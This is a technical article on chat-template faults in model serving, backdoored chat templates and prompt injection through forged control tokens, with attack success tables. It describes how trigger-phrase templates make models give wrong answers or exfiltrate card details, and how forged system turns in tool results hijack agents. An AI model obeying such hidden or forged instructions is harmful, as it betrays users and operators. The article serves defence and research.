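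Zinkevich recommends saving the exact inputs that the live system gives the model and training on those. YouTube switched its home page to this method, which improved recommendations and simplified the code. If a team can't save every input, a small sample is enough to check for skew between training and use. The same example should give exactly the same result in both, so any difference probably comes from an engineering error.

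A company that hosts someone else's open model usually can't retrain it to suit its own server, so its server has to reproduce the developer's format. For a language model, the input to log is the sequence of token IDs.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Moonshot AI built its open model Kimi K2 for agent work, which often requires the model to reply with a tool call. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running this test on Kimi K2 served with vLLM. The model made 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service.

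In most of the failures, the model wrote ordinary text and stopped. To find out why, the engineer built the prompts outside vLLM with the model's own template function and sent them to vLLM's raw completion endpoint. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault lay in how vLLM used the template.

vLLM had been leaving out the generation prompt. As a security measure, it passes a template function only those options that the function lists by name. Kimi K2's function accepted the generation-prompt option through a catch-all for unlisted ones, so vLLM discarded it without an error message. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model carried on the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. Moonshot fixed this by listing the option explicitly in the model's configuration. The engineer also submitted a change to vLLM that lets standard template options through.

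The next fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. An assistant message that consists only of a tool call has an empty string as its text. vLLM converted this string into a list with one empty item, but the template expected a string and printed the list into the prompt as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. Earlier turns therefore looked as if the model had written a scrap of code before calling a tool. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

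The hosting company Fireworks found a similar fault with a later model, Kimi K2.5. According to Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap*, some client programs send an explicit null value for the reasoning in earlier turns, and this value ended up in the prompt as a word such as "none". Developers noticed answers that mentioned "none" for no apparent reason, and tool calls became less reliable. Fireworks now removes the null field before it builds the prompt.

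The last Kimi K2 fault involved tool-call identifiers. The model's format requires identifiers such as "functions.search:2", but a conversation history from another system might contain "search:0". The model sometimes copied the shorter form, and when vLLM's parser found no full stop, it discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming every identifier in the history before passing it to the model. The engineer advises other hosts to do the same and has proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM.

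With the updated template, the model attempted 1,325 calls on vLLM, and 318 failed validation. The post's table lists 1,007 valid calls, although its text gives 971.

To judge whether a host's model calls tools at the right moments, the verifier treats the official service's decisions as correct. *Precision* P is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and *recall* R is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. The verifier combines them as

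F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

vLLM's precision was 81.96% and its recall 85.24%, which gives an F1 of 83.57%. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, the average F1 was 84%, because the model's choices vary at random. After the repairs, then, vLLM agreed with the official service about as well as the service agreed with itself.

The remaining gap was in the validity of the calls, because the model on vLLM sometimes called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available in the current request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents such calls by restricting which tokens the model can produce. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Some of the difference between an open model and its official service can therefore come from software the developer runs around the model, which correcting the template will not reproduce.

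### Comparing hosts with the official service

Moonshot AI began testing hosts because customers were choosing them by price and speed and could easily miss differences in accuracy. The table gives some of its results from 15 November 2025 for hosts serving the same version of Kimi K2. The hosts may have fixed their faults since then.

| Host or software | F1 against the official service | Tool calls attempted | Share valid |
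|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Every tool call from Groq's service was valid, so a test of validity alone would have passed it, even though it often differed from the official service in when it called a tool. A wrong template could cause these differences, but so could unsuitable sampling settings or heavily compressed weights.

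Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported strange benchmark scores, many of which came from incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot fixed those settings on its own service for when the model reasons before answering. It then compared various hosts with the official service and found widespread differences in quality.

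The new verifier first checks that a host enforces the required settings. It then runs two image tests and a set of hard mathematics problems whose long answers can expose memory faults and damage from compression. It also keeps the tool-call test, and Moonshot separately runs an unreleased test on full coding tasks. The full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot plans to publish a leaderboard and gives hosts early access to models so they can find faults before release.

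None of these tests measures refusals, so a host could match the official service's scores on all of them while its copy of the model answered many more harmful requests.

### Kimi K3 and its unofficial templates

Most developers write their chat templates in Jinja, a language for inserting text into a layout. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, came with a Python program instead. As vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains, this program builds the token sequence directly, without producing one long string for the tokenizer to split. It can therefore give the control tokens their reserved numbers while encoding everything from users and tools as ordinary text.

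vLLM's published code for Kimi K3 hands the final encoding to the program that came with the model, in line with Zinkevich's advice to share code between training and serving. But vLLM also has a version written in Rust, and some other software can use only Jinja templates. One example is llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Unsloth, a company that repackages open models, published a Jinja template for Kimi K3 within hours of the release.

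Moonshot's program runs without the model's weights or a GPU, so anyone can check another template against it. The developer of ChatLint, a tool for testing chat templates, did this and posted the results on Unsloth's page for the model. Unsloth's template produced the same output as Moonshot's program for none of the 1,176 conversations that made tools available and for 419 of the 824 that didn't.

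Every conversation with tools differed because the two programs ordered and spaced the fields of a tool's description differently. The model therefore receives different tokens, although the description means the same either way and a note in Unsloth's template calls the difference cosmetic. The comparison covered only the prompts, so it doesn't show whether the model behaved differently.

A less common difference was clearly an error, because it matched tool results with the wrong tools. Suppose the model requests the weather and the time in Zurich in a single turn, and the time arrives first. Moonshot's program puts the results back in the order of the calls. Unsloth's template put the labels in that order but left the results in order of arrival, so "14:00" appeared as the weather tool's answer. An agent that runs two permission checks at once could confuse their answers in the same way.

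The ChatLint developer also wrote a replacement template and offered it on Moonshot AI's page for the model. It matched Moonshot's program on all 24,000 randomly generated conversations and on 292 of 296 renderings of hand-designed cases. Its one documented limitation is that, as a Jinja template, it cannot parse tool arguments that arrive as a string of JSON, a common data format. Moonshot's program can parse the string and lay out each argument separately. OpenAI's interface returns arguments as JSON strings, so a server that stores these replies unchanged will run into the problem.

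The developer had also tested the replacement in llama.cpp's template engine, but another contributor found that two builds of llama.cpp failed whenever a tool result followed a tool call. The template's "items" variable clashed with a built-in function of the same name. After the developer renamed the variable, all 28 of the contributor's reference tests passed. The fault would not have appeared in Hugging Face's library, so a team has to run its comparison in the exact software that will serve the model.

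Even a perfect match can hide a safety problem. Moonshot's program skips any message whose role it doesn't recognise, without raising an error. One such role is "developer", which is now preferred to "system" for an operator's instructions in OpenAI's interface. If an operator puts limits on the model in a developer message and the host doesn't relabel it, the model never receives them. A faithful copy of the program skips the same message, so comparing the two shows no difference.

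Faulty templates appear to be common. Only 14 of the 786 templates in ChatLint's collection pass its checks without an error or a warning. However, the checks reflect ChatLint's own standard, and many of the warnings may be harmless.

### Faults inside a closed service

A company that serves only its own models can also introduce faults, and not all of them involve formatting. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third was a compiler bug that could make the software overlook the most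 probable next token.

These errors all came from which servers handled a request and how the software chose the next token, not from formatting, so comparing prompts would not have revealed them.

Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, missed the problem. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and planned to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

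The evidence in all these production cases concerns capability or general quality. Google Play counted installs, vLLM and Moonshot counted tool calls, and Anthropic investigated complaints about poor answers. None of the accounts compares refusals of harmful requests before and after a repair.

The missing generation prompt on vLLM is the fault most likely to have affected safety. vLLM was leaving out most or all of the template tokens after the instruction, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests, removing those tokens greatly reduced refusals. vLLM's post identifies both the old and new versions of Kimi K2's configuration, so a researcher could still measure how much the fault changed the model's refusals. Anthropic's compiler bug could also have mattered if it excluded the token that would have started a refusal.

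### Templates altered on purpose

Someone who redistributes a model can change its behaviour by editing its chat template, without changing the weights. Many people run open models from GGUF files, which contain the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template. Developers usually publish the full-sized weights, and volunteers or other companies convert them into smaller GGUF files. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, containing 3,130 different templates.

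In one *backdoor* attack, a modified template adds a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system message when the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. Without the phrase, the modified template produces exactly the same prompt as the original. The control tokens stay in their usual places, so the model is working in a familiar format, but it follows an instruction that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

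Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families with the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase. When the hidden instruction was to give subtly wrong answers, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Without the phrase, or with the original template, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Another hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models did so in about 90% of answers when the link was meant to be visible, and never when the backdoor was inactive. Results were similar in four different serving programs.

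The method also worked on agents. In one set of simulated tasks, the backdoor made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's goal in 60.9% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 68.9%. The rate was at most 0.8% when the backdoor was inactive. Qwen3-8B reached only 19.2%, which Fogel and colleagues attribute to the model focusing on the user's task or running out of tokens while reasoning. In all four trials with a shopping agent, it sent the buyer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally.

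Defences against prompt injection did little, because they check material such as web pages and emails for instructions, but the template puts its instruction in the system message. One defence reduced the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent could no longer complete any of its legitimate tasks.

In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar backdoor to make models misclassify text. They tested six open models on five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews or sorting products into categories. The hidden instruction was to choose the attacker's label whenever a particular word appeared in the text.

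With Llama-3.1-70B, this succeeded for 99.6% of the film reviews (50% by chance) but only 35.6% of the time on the product task (16.7% by chance). Accuracy on ordinary text usually changed little. Three closed models followed the instruction between 91% and 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues could not change those models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system message. The high rates therefore show how reliably the models obey such an instruction, but the test did not involve tampering with a closed service.

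Both teams found that Hugging Face's automatic security scans missed their altered templates. The scans check for malware and unsafe files, but these templates contain only ordinary text and standard template commands. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether each template contained harmful instructions. It flagged altered templates in 15 of 200 attempts and never flagged a clean one. A newer model might well do better, but the task is hard because an instruction to assign a label can look harmless.

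A direct comparison with the developer's published template is more reliable, because added lines stand out even if someone has tried to disguise them. Fogel and colleagues point out that many organisations customise their templates for legitimate reasons, so a large platform that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms. A company checking the one model it plans to serve can avoid this problem by reading every changed line. Fogel and colleagues also suggest scanning for templates that search a user's message for specific words and then add instructions, although an attacker could hide this pattern.

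Neither study used an instruction hidden in the template to switch off refusals, but Shen and colleagues' search for harmful templates suggests that this would be easy. Someone who repackages a model could include such a template, and users would have little reason to suspect it.

The template can also strengthen refusals. When Fogel and colleagues put safety instructions in both the template and the system message, the models' refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by an average of 12.5%. The models refused none of the harmless prompts, but these were simple factual questions, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle harmless requests that look suspicious. The experiment also covered only one model per family.

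### Comparing token numbers before release

The comparison starts with a trusted reference, which for an open model is the template or rendering program in the developer's repository. A team should record its exact version and its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The server can then recompute the hash whenever it starts and stop if it doesn't match the recorded one. The team should do the same for the tokenizer and its settings, and keep the serving software at a fixed version. Kimi K2's template worked when the engineer called it directly and failed only with vLLM, so checking the template file alone would not have revealed the fault.

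Pinning the version also preserves any bugs in it. A host that kept Kimi K2's first configuration would have missed Moonshot's repairs. When the developer publishes a new version, the team should read the changes, repeat the comparison and then record the new hash.

Next, the team needs a fixed set of conversations that includes the situations in which templates tend to fail. The faults found so far suggest at least these:

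| Conversation | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A single user message with no system message | A missing generation prompt, or an unexpected default system message |
| Safety instructions in a system message, then in a developer message | Instructions that disappear |
| An earlier turn with a tool call and no text | Empty text printed as code |
| An earlier turn whose reasoning is null | Stray words such as "none" |
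| Two tool calls whose results arrive in reverse order | Results attached to the wrong tool |
| The same tool arguments as structured data and as a string | Two layouts for the same call |
| The same question with reasoning on and off | A wrong ending to the prompt |
| A user message containing the model's own markers | User text that turns into control tokens |

The team renders each conversation with both the training code and the server, then compares the two lists of token IDs. A host without the training code can use the developer's reference program instead. vLLM can return the token IDs it used, which the engineer who repaired Kimi K2 calls the "ultimate ground truth" for subtle faults. Agent conversations need this check after every turn because re-encoding the text can change earlier tokens.

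hamel.dev gives an example from the opening of a Llama-2 prompt, which the fine-tuning program Axolotl encodes in pieces and Hugging Face's template joins before encoding.

| Position | Axolotl | Hugging Face's template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Start of text |
| 2 | 518 | 29961 | Opening bracket, with a space before it in Axolotl's version |
| 3 | 25580 | 25580 | The letters "INST" |
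| 4 | 29962 | 29962 | Closing bracket |

If a team fine-tuned with Axolotl and served the model with the other template, every conversation would begin with a token that the fine-tuned model had not seen in that position. To find the cause of such a mismatch, the team should start at the first position where the token lists differ. One missing token shifts everything after it, so fixing the first difference may remove many of the later ones.

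Some differences are expected, such as the current date in Llama 3.1's sample system message, so the team should set the same date in both programs. A missing safety instruction or a change in the last few tokens should stop a release. For any other difference, the simplest policy is to remove it. If that is impractical, the team should measure refusals with and without the difference, even if it looks as trivial as the extra space in Lin and colleagues' tests.

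Matching tokens show only that the model receives the right input. To find faults like Anthropic's, a host can give the same tokens to its own server and a reference copy of the model, then compare the next-token probabilities. Fireworks does this, then tests multi-turn conversations with reasoning and tool use, where it finds most of the subtle faults. It also advises hosts to compare a published template with the output of the developer's own service, which may prepare prompts differently. None of the tests Fireworks lists covers refusals, so a host should also run harmful requests, and harmless ones that look suspicious, on both its server and the reference copy.

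After release, the host can apply Zinkevich's advice and check a small sample of live conversations in the same way. Token numbers can be turned back into text, so logging them also records what users wrote. Anthropic found that its privacy rules slowed its investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations in which users had encountered the bugs. A host can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the tokens on the server as each sampled request arrives and storing only whether they matched, where they first differed and which software versions were involved.

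## Keeping outside text from acting as control tokens

A server can use the correct template and still give the model a prompt containing forged control tokens. In training, only the template adds control tokens, so a turn-start token always marks the start of a real turn. In deployment, a user's message or a tool result may contain the text of such a token, and some servers convert that text into the token itself. The model then receives a turn boundary that the host never added.

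Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives the example of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, whose tokenizer by default encodes the string that marks the assistant's turn as the single token 32001. With one setting changed, it encodes the same string as six ordinary tokens. The title's comparison to SQL injection comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In that attack, a website inserts a visitor's input into a database command, and the database executes part of the input as if the site's programmer had written it.

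This fault can also crash a server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes text-only prompts that contained the text of vLLM's placeholders for images or video. vLLM treated them as real placeholders, looked for image data that didn't exist and crashed. Version 0.20.0 fixed the problem. For agents, the larger risk is prompt injection, because someone who can forge a turn can make a line in a web page look like an instruction from the user or operator.

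### How much a forged turn adds

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compares two ways of hiding instructions in tool results. One uses plain text with an attention-grabbing opening, and the other puts the same words into forged system and user turns written in the target model's own template. The paper uses two public test suites. InjecAgent gives an agent a single tampered tool result and checks whether it calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs complete tasks, such as booking travel or managing a bank account, and checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

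| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged turns | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.13 | 45.90 | 5.18 | 32.05 |

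GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss ignored nearly every plain-text injection, so a test without forged turns would have made them look safe. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's attack success rate changed little on InjecAgent because its template separates roles only lightly. That doesn't explain why the rate tripled on AgentDojo.

Forged turns also worked on closed models whose templates the researchers didn't know. On InjecAgent, forging turns with Qwen's template raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% against GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The services may have encoded the forged markers as control tokens, or the models may have responded to text that merely looked like a new turn. A host needs to know which, because it can easily change how its tokenizer encodes a string but has much less control over how the model interprets the string.

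### The same text with different tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, separated the two explanations by keeping the text fixed and changing only its token numbers. They took 400 cases of each of InjecAgent's two kinds of attack. In "direct harm" cases the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool, and in "data stealing" cases to send out the user's data. The forged text closed the tool result, opened a system turn with the attacker's instruction and then reopened a user turn. The researchers ran each case in four versions:

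| Version | Forged markers in the tool result |
|---|---|
| Reserved | Real control tokens, as the tokenizer produces by default |
| Split | The same characters as ordinary tokens |
| Matched | Real control tokens, with as many tokens in total as Split |
| Plaintext | No markers, only role labels in plain words, such as "System:" |

Matched is there because splitting the markers adds 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, and unusual token sequences can change a model's behaviour by themselves. To make Matched, the researchers broke up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until it had the same length as Split. Reserved, Split and Matched all decode to exactly the same text. The *identity gap* is then

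Δ = attack success rate (Matched) − attack success rate (Split)

computed on the same cases. Zhan and colleagues repeated each run three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant every time. Success rates are in percent and gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
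| | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

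On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered the success rate by 39 to 66 points. Matched stayed within 1.7 points of Reserved throughout, so the extra tokens had almost no effect. Moving the extra tokens right next to the markers didn't remove the gap. Running the models with a second program gave similar results.

The gap also appeared in complete tasks. Over 409 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, it was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. In the banking tasks, splitting the markers cut the attack success rate against Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%. The drop in points was larger on InjecAgent, where far more of the attacks on Llama-3.1 succeeded before splitting.

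### Why Qwen3-8B is different

Qwen3-8B obeyed most of the forged turns even when the markers were ordinary text. It seems to recognise its own markers by their spelling. When the researchers capitalised the first letter of each split marker, the success rate fell by 39.1 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on the other models.

The model also needed its reasoning to do this. With reasoning switched off, the success rate for Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rates with real control tokens rose slightly, so the gap grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. The model apparently treats whatever follows a control token as a new turn immediately, but has to infer from ordinary text that a new turn has begun.

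The 8-point direct-harm gap on Qwen3-8B also varies with the forged conversation used. Two other conversations gave gaps of −0.3 and 18.8 points. With the same two conversations, the gap on Llama-3.1 stayed between 54.6 and 61.5 points. A host that tested Qwen3-8B with only one forged conversation could therefore find that encoding has a substantial effect or none.

An earlier experiment on the same model had found almost no effect. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split the markers into single characters, and the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relies on tag-like syntax and not on particular control tokens. Removing the brackets from the markers cut the probability to 0.05%, so syntax clearly does affect Qwen3-8B.

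Zhan and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the use of probability as the measure. A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If the model is choosing between two tools and the attacker's tool has a logit 12 higher than the other's, its probability is 99.999%. Halving that lead to 6 lowers the probability only to 99.8%. Deng and colleagues had also selected cases in which the attack already worked, so the probabilities started close to 100%.

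Zhan and colleagues applied the same measure to their own cases. On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers into characters lowered the probability from 99.998% to 99.860%, which reproduces the earlier result. On Llama-3.1, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. When Qwen3-8B wrote complete responses, the same split lowered attack success by 54 points compared with a control of equal length. Their version of the probability measure cannot detect cases in which the model would have called no tool, because the prompt already contains the start of a tool call.

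### What training teaches the model about control tokens

A model starts processing each token by using its number to look up a learned list of numbers, called the token's *embedding*. Zhan and colleagues changed only the embeddings at the marker positions in the forged prompts. On Llama-3.1, using a different control token's embedding gave a direct-harm success rate of 96.1%, compared with 98.2% for the original. The average embedding of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker gave only 58.4%, but the single ordinary embedding closest to the marker's gave 98.4%. On Qwen3-8B, another control token's embedding also kept the attack at full strength, while the closest ordinary embedding did no better than splitting the markers. So the attack doesn't depend on one particular token number, and on Llama-3.1 it doesn't require a control token.

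Models seem to learn to prefer real control tokens during the training that turns a base model into a chat model. The researchers compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Counting tool calls would not have been a fair test because base models don't end their turns. Instead, the researchers subtracted the logit of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool, then measured how much higher this difference was with real control tokens than with ordinary tokens.

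| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Real control tokens had a clear advantage in all three instruction-tuned models but in none of the base models. Three pairs is a small sample, and the sizes vary widely, but the direction makes sense. During instruction tuning, control tokens appear only at genuine boundaries, so a model would learn to treat them as reliable. Teaching a model the layout of a conversation therefore also makes forged control tokens more effective.

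### Encoding outside text as ordinary text

The most direct remedy is to make sure that outside text can never produce a control token. Mistral's *Control Tokens* explains how the company changed its format to do this. Its first tokenizer encoded the markers around a user's instruction as ordinary text, so a user could type them and break the template. Later versions use control tokens that exist only as numbers, which the software inserts after encoding each message separately. Moonshot's program for Kimi K3 works on the same principle.

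This protection depends on the serving software following the same procedure. Hugging Face's template function instead joins everything into one text before the tokenizer encodes it, so nothing distinguishes a marker from the template from one that a user typed. In 2024 Willison thought the function should handle such text correctly but wanted confirmation. When Zhan and colleagues tested vLLM 0.11.0 by placing six markers in user messages and tool results, the model received every one as a control token, which suggests that hosts can't assume such text is handled correctly.

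Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documents an option called `split_special_tokens`, off by default, which encodes the strings of control tokens as ordinary text. A host has to apply the option to outside text alone, before joining that text to the template, because applying it to the finished prompt would also split the template's own markers.

Even then, the option fails to split many of the tokens that matter most to agents. A tokenizer's configuration lists the tokens the developer added to the ordinary vocabulary and labels each one as special or not. The option splits only those labeled special. Developers normally label turn boundaries as special, but often don't do the same for the tokens that enclose tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The tokenizer keeps these whole even when the option is on, and it doesn't report an error.

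Zhan and colleagues examined how common this is among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer, which left 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 of the 400 models, the option left at least one tool or reasoning token intact. These configurations had a median of four such tokens and a maximum of 19. The counts include only tokens that someone could introduce through the text of a message. Qwen3, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 all have such tokens, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss have none.

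Forging these tokens succeeded less often than forging a system turn, by 18 to 51 percentage points across four models. But the attack still succeeded 9.4 to 19.9 points more often with real control tokens than with the same text in ordinary tokens, and a host could not have removed that advantage by switching on the option. Web pages, emails and files reach an agent through this part of the prompt.

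Zhan and colleagues' own encoder keeps outside text from becoming control tokens by tracking where text came from. It encodes the template with the normal tokenizer and outside text with a copy that cannot match added tokens, then joins the results. The copy must keep the rest of the tokenizer. They warn against calling the tokenizer's core splitting algorithm directly, which drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. Tests that use only control strings would miss these errors. Kimi K2 needs another step because five of its tool tokens belong to the base vocabulary, so the core algorithm can produce them by itself.

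The defense appears to have little effect on ordinary use. The encoder changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo, so Qwen-style agents should behave as before when there is no attack. In a test on 57 user tasks, the defended system completed 69.0% and the undefended one 64.9%. This difference was within chance, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The encoder does change the tokens in text that quotes control strings, such as a guide to chat templates, but the text remains readable.

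### Deleting or rejecting control strings

A host can also delete control strings from outside text, which is simple but damages legitimate content. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a chat template would receive the file with its markers missing. Nothing in the prompt indicates that text was removed.

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, is stricter. In GeneNetwork's copy of the code, the encoding function raises an error by default when text matches a control token because, according to a comment, such text could be used to trick the model. An error is safer than silently accepting the token, but the host has to decide what happens next. If the agent stops, anyone can block its work by putting a control token on a web page it reads.

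Filters that look for exact strings are also easy to get around. Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in their forged templates, and the forged turns still succeeded more often than plain-text injections on all three models they tested. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues found in *MetaBreak* (2025) that ordinary tokens nearly equivalent to control tokens can defeat simple filters. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models also infer roles from the style of a text.

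Some hosts use a separate detector that reads tool results and removes suspicious ones. Chang and colleagues tried two detectors with Qwen3 and Grok-3. Both reduced successful attacks, but they discarded the entire tool result whenever they flagged it, so the agents often couldn't finish the user's task. Adding warnings to the prompt, putting delimiters around outside text or repeating the user's request reduced them less. With those measures in place, forged turns still succeeded more often than plain-text injections did with no defence.

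### Separating instructions from data

Correct encoding marks where the real turns begin and end, but the model also has to use those boundaries. Ye and colleagues tested this with probes that estimate which role a model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text placed inside each role's markers, so only the markers could distinguish the roles. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role. It scored 83% with no markers and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside a user turn.

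This result is compatible with the fixed-text experiment, in which control tokens made a large difference, because the two experiments changed different things. Ye and colleagues changed the genuine markers around text whose style already indicated its source. Zhan and colleagues kept the style the same and changed whether forged boundaries inside the text were real control tokens. A model can rely on both style and control tokens, and the results for Qwen3-8B show that models differ in how much they rely on each.

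Developers can train models to prioritize instructions from more trusted roles, or to ignore instructions inside text labelled as data. Zhan and colleagues list StruQ, SecAlign and OpenAI's instruction hierarchy among these approaches but did not test them. They also cite evidence that fine-tuned models may learn to identify roles by shortcuts, such as the task type or how close the text is to the start of the prompt. Their fixed-text comparison would be a useful check on such training. If a trained model resists familiar wording but the gap between real and split control tokens stays as large as before, the model has learned to recognize known attacks but not to ignore forged boundaries.

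Another approach, *ASIDE* (2025), changes the embeddings. The host labels each piece of text as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so the same word has a different embedding in an email than in the user's request. Of eight angles tried on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees gave the best score for separating instructions from data, 71.4%. In principle, the rotation also covers tokens that merely resemble control tokens, because it applies to all outside text. But the score doesn't measure how many attacks succeed, and adding the method to a finished model requires further training. The method also fails if the host labels an email as an instruction.

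### Limiting what the agent can do

Since some injections will probably still work, the remaining defence is to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, an agent asked to summarise a web page also had access to a command line and a file of secrets, and the attack succeeded when the agent uploaded that file. Summarising the page required neither. Without them, the same injection could distort the summary but couldn't leak the secrets, however convincing the forged turn was.

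Many agents need more access than that. An assistant that answers email has to read private messages and send new ones, which is all an attacker needs to steal data. The host can still require the user's approval before the agent writes to a new address. Zhan and colleagues also mention designs that isolate untrusted data from an agent's control flow (its decisions about which actions to take). An agent might decide on its list of tool calls before it opens any email. This suits predictable tasks, but it would be hard to apply when the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests.

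### What correct encoding can achieve

The large reductions in the fixed-text experiment were measured against an attacker who kept using the original markers after the defence had turned them into ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues also tested an attacker who adapts. For each model, they tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers on a separate set of cases and kept the best. The table gives success rates for direct harm, in percent.

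| Model | Best attack without the defence | Original markers, encoded as ordinary text | Best alternative against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 75.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 39.7 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 11.1 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 72.6 |

The defence lowered this attacker's success rate by 1.6 to 12.2 points. Even without a search, an attacker could drop the markers and use plain text, which succeeded 51.6% of the time against Llama-3.1.

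Correct encoding is still worth having. It stops accidental control tokens, including those in harmless documents. On three of the four models, it also greatly weakened attacks that copied the model's public template unchanged. It takes little effort and needs no retraining. But it can't make a model treat outside text as mere information, so a host shouldn't give an agent more access just because its tokenizer is set up correctly.

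A host can check the encoding without running the model. For every added token in the tokenizer's configuration, whether or not it is labeled "special", the host puts the token's string into a user message and then into a tool result. It builds the full prompt with the production software and checks that the token's ID never appears within the outside text. The test should also include accents, emoji and leading spaces, to catch an encoder that blocks control tokens but damages ordinary writing. Customers of a closed service usually can't see token IDs, so they depend on the provider to run this check and directly control only the tools and data they give the agent.

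## Keeping token boundaries the same in training and use

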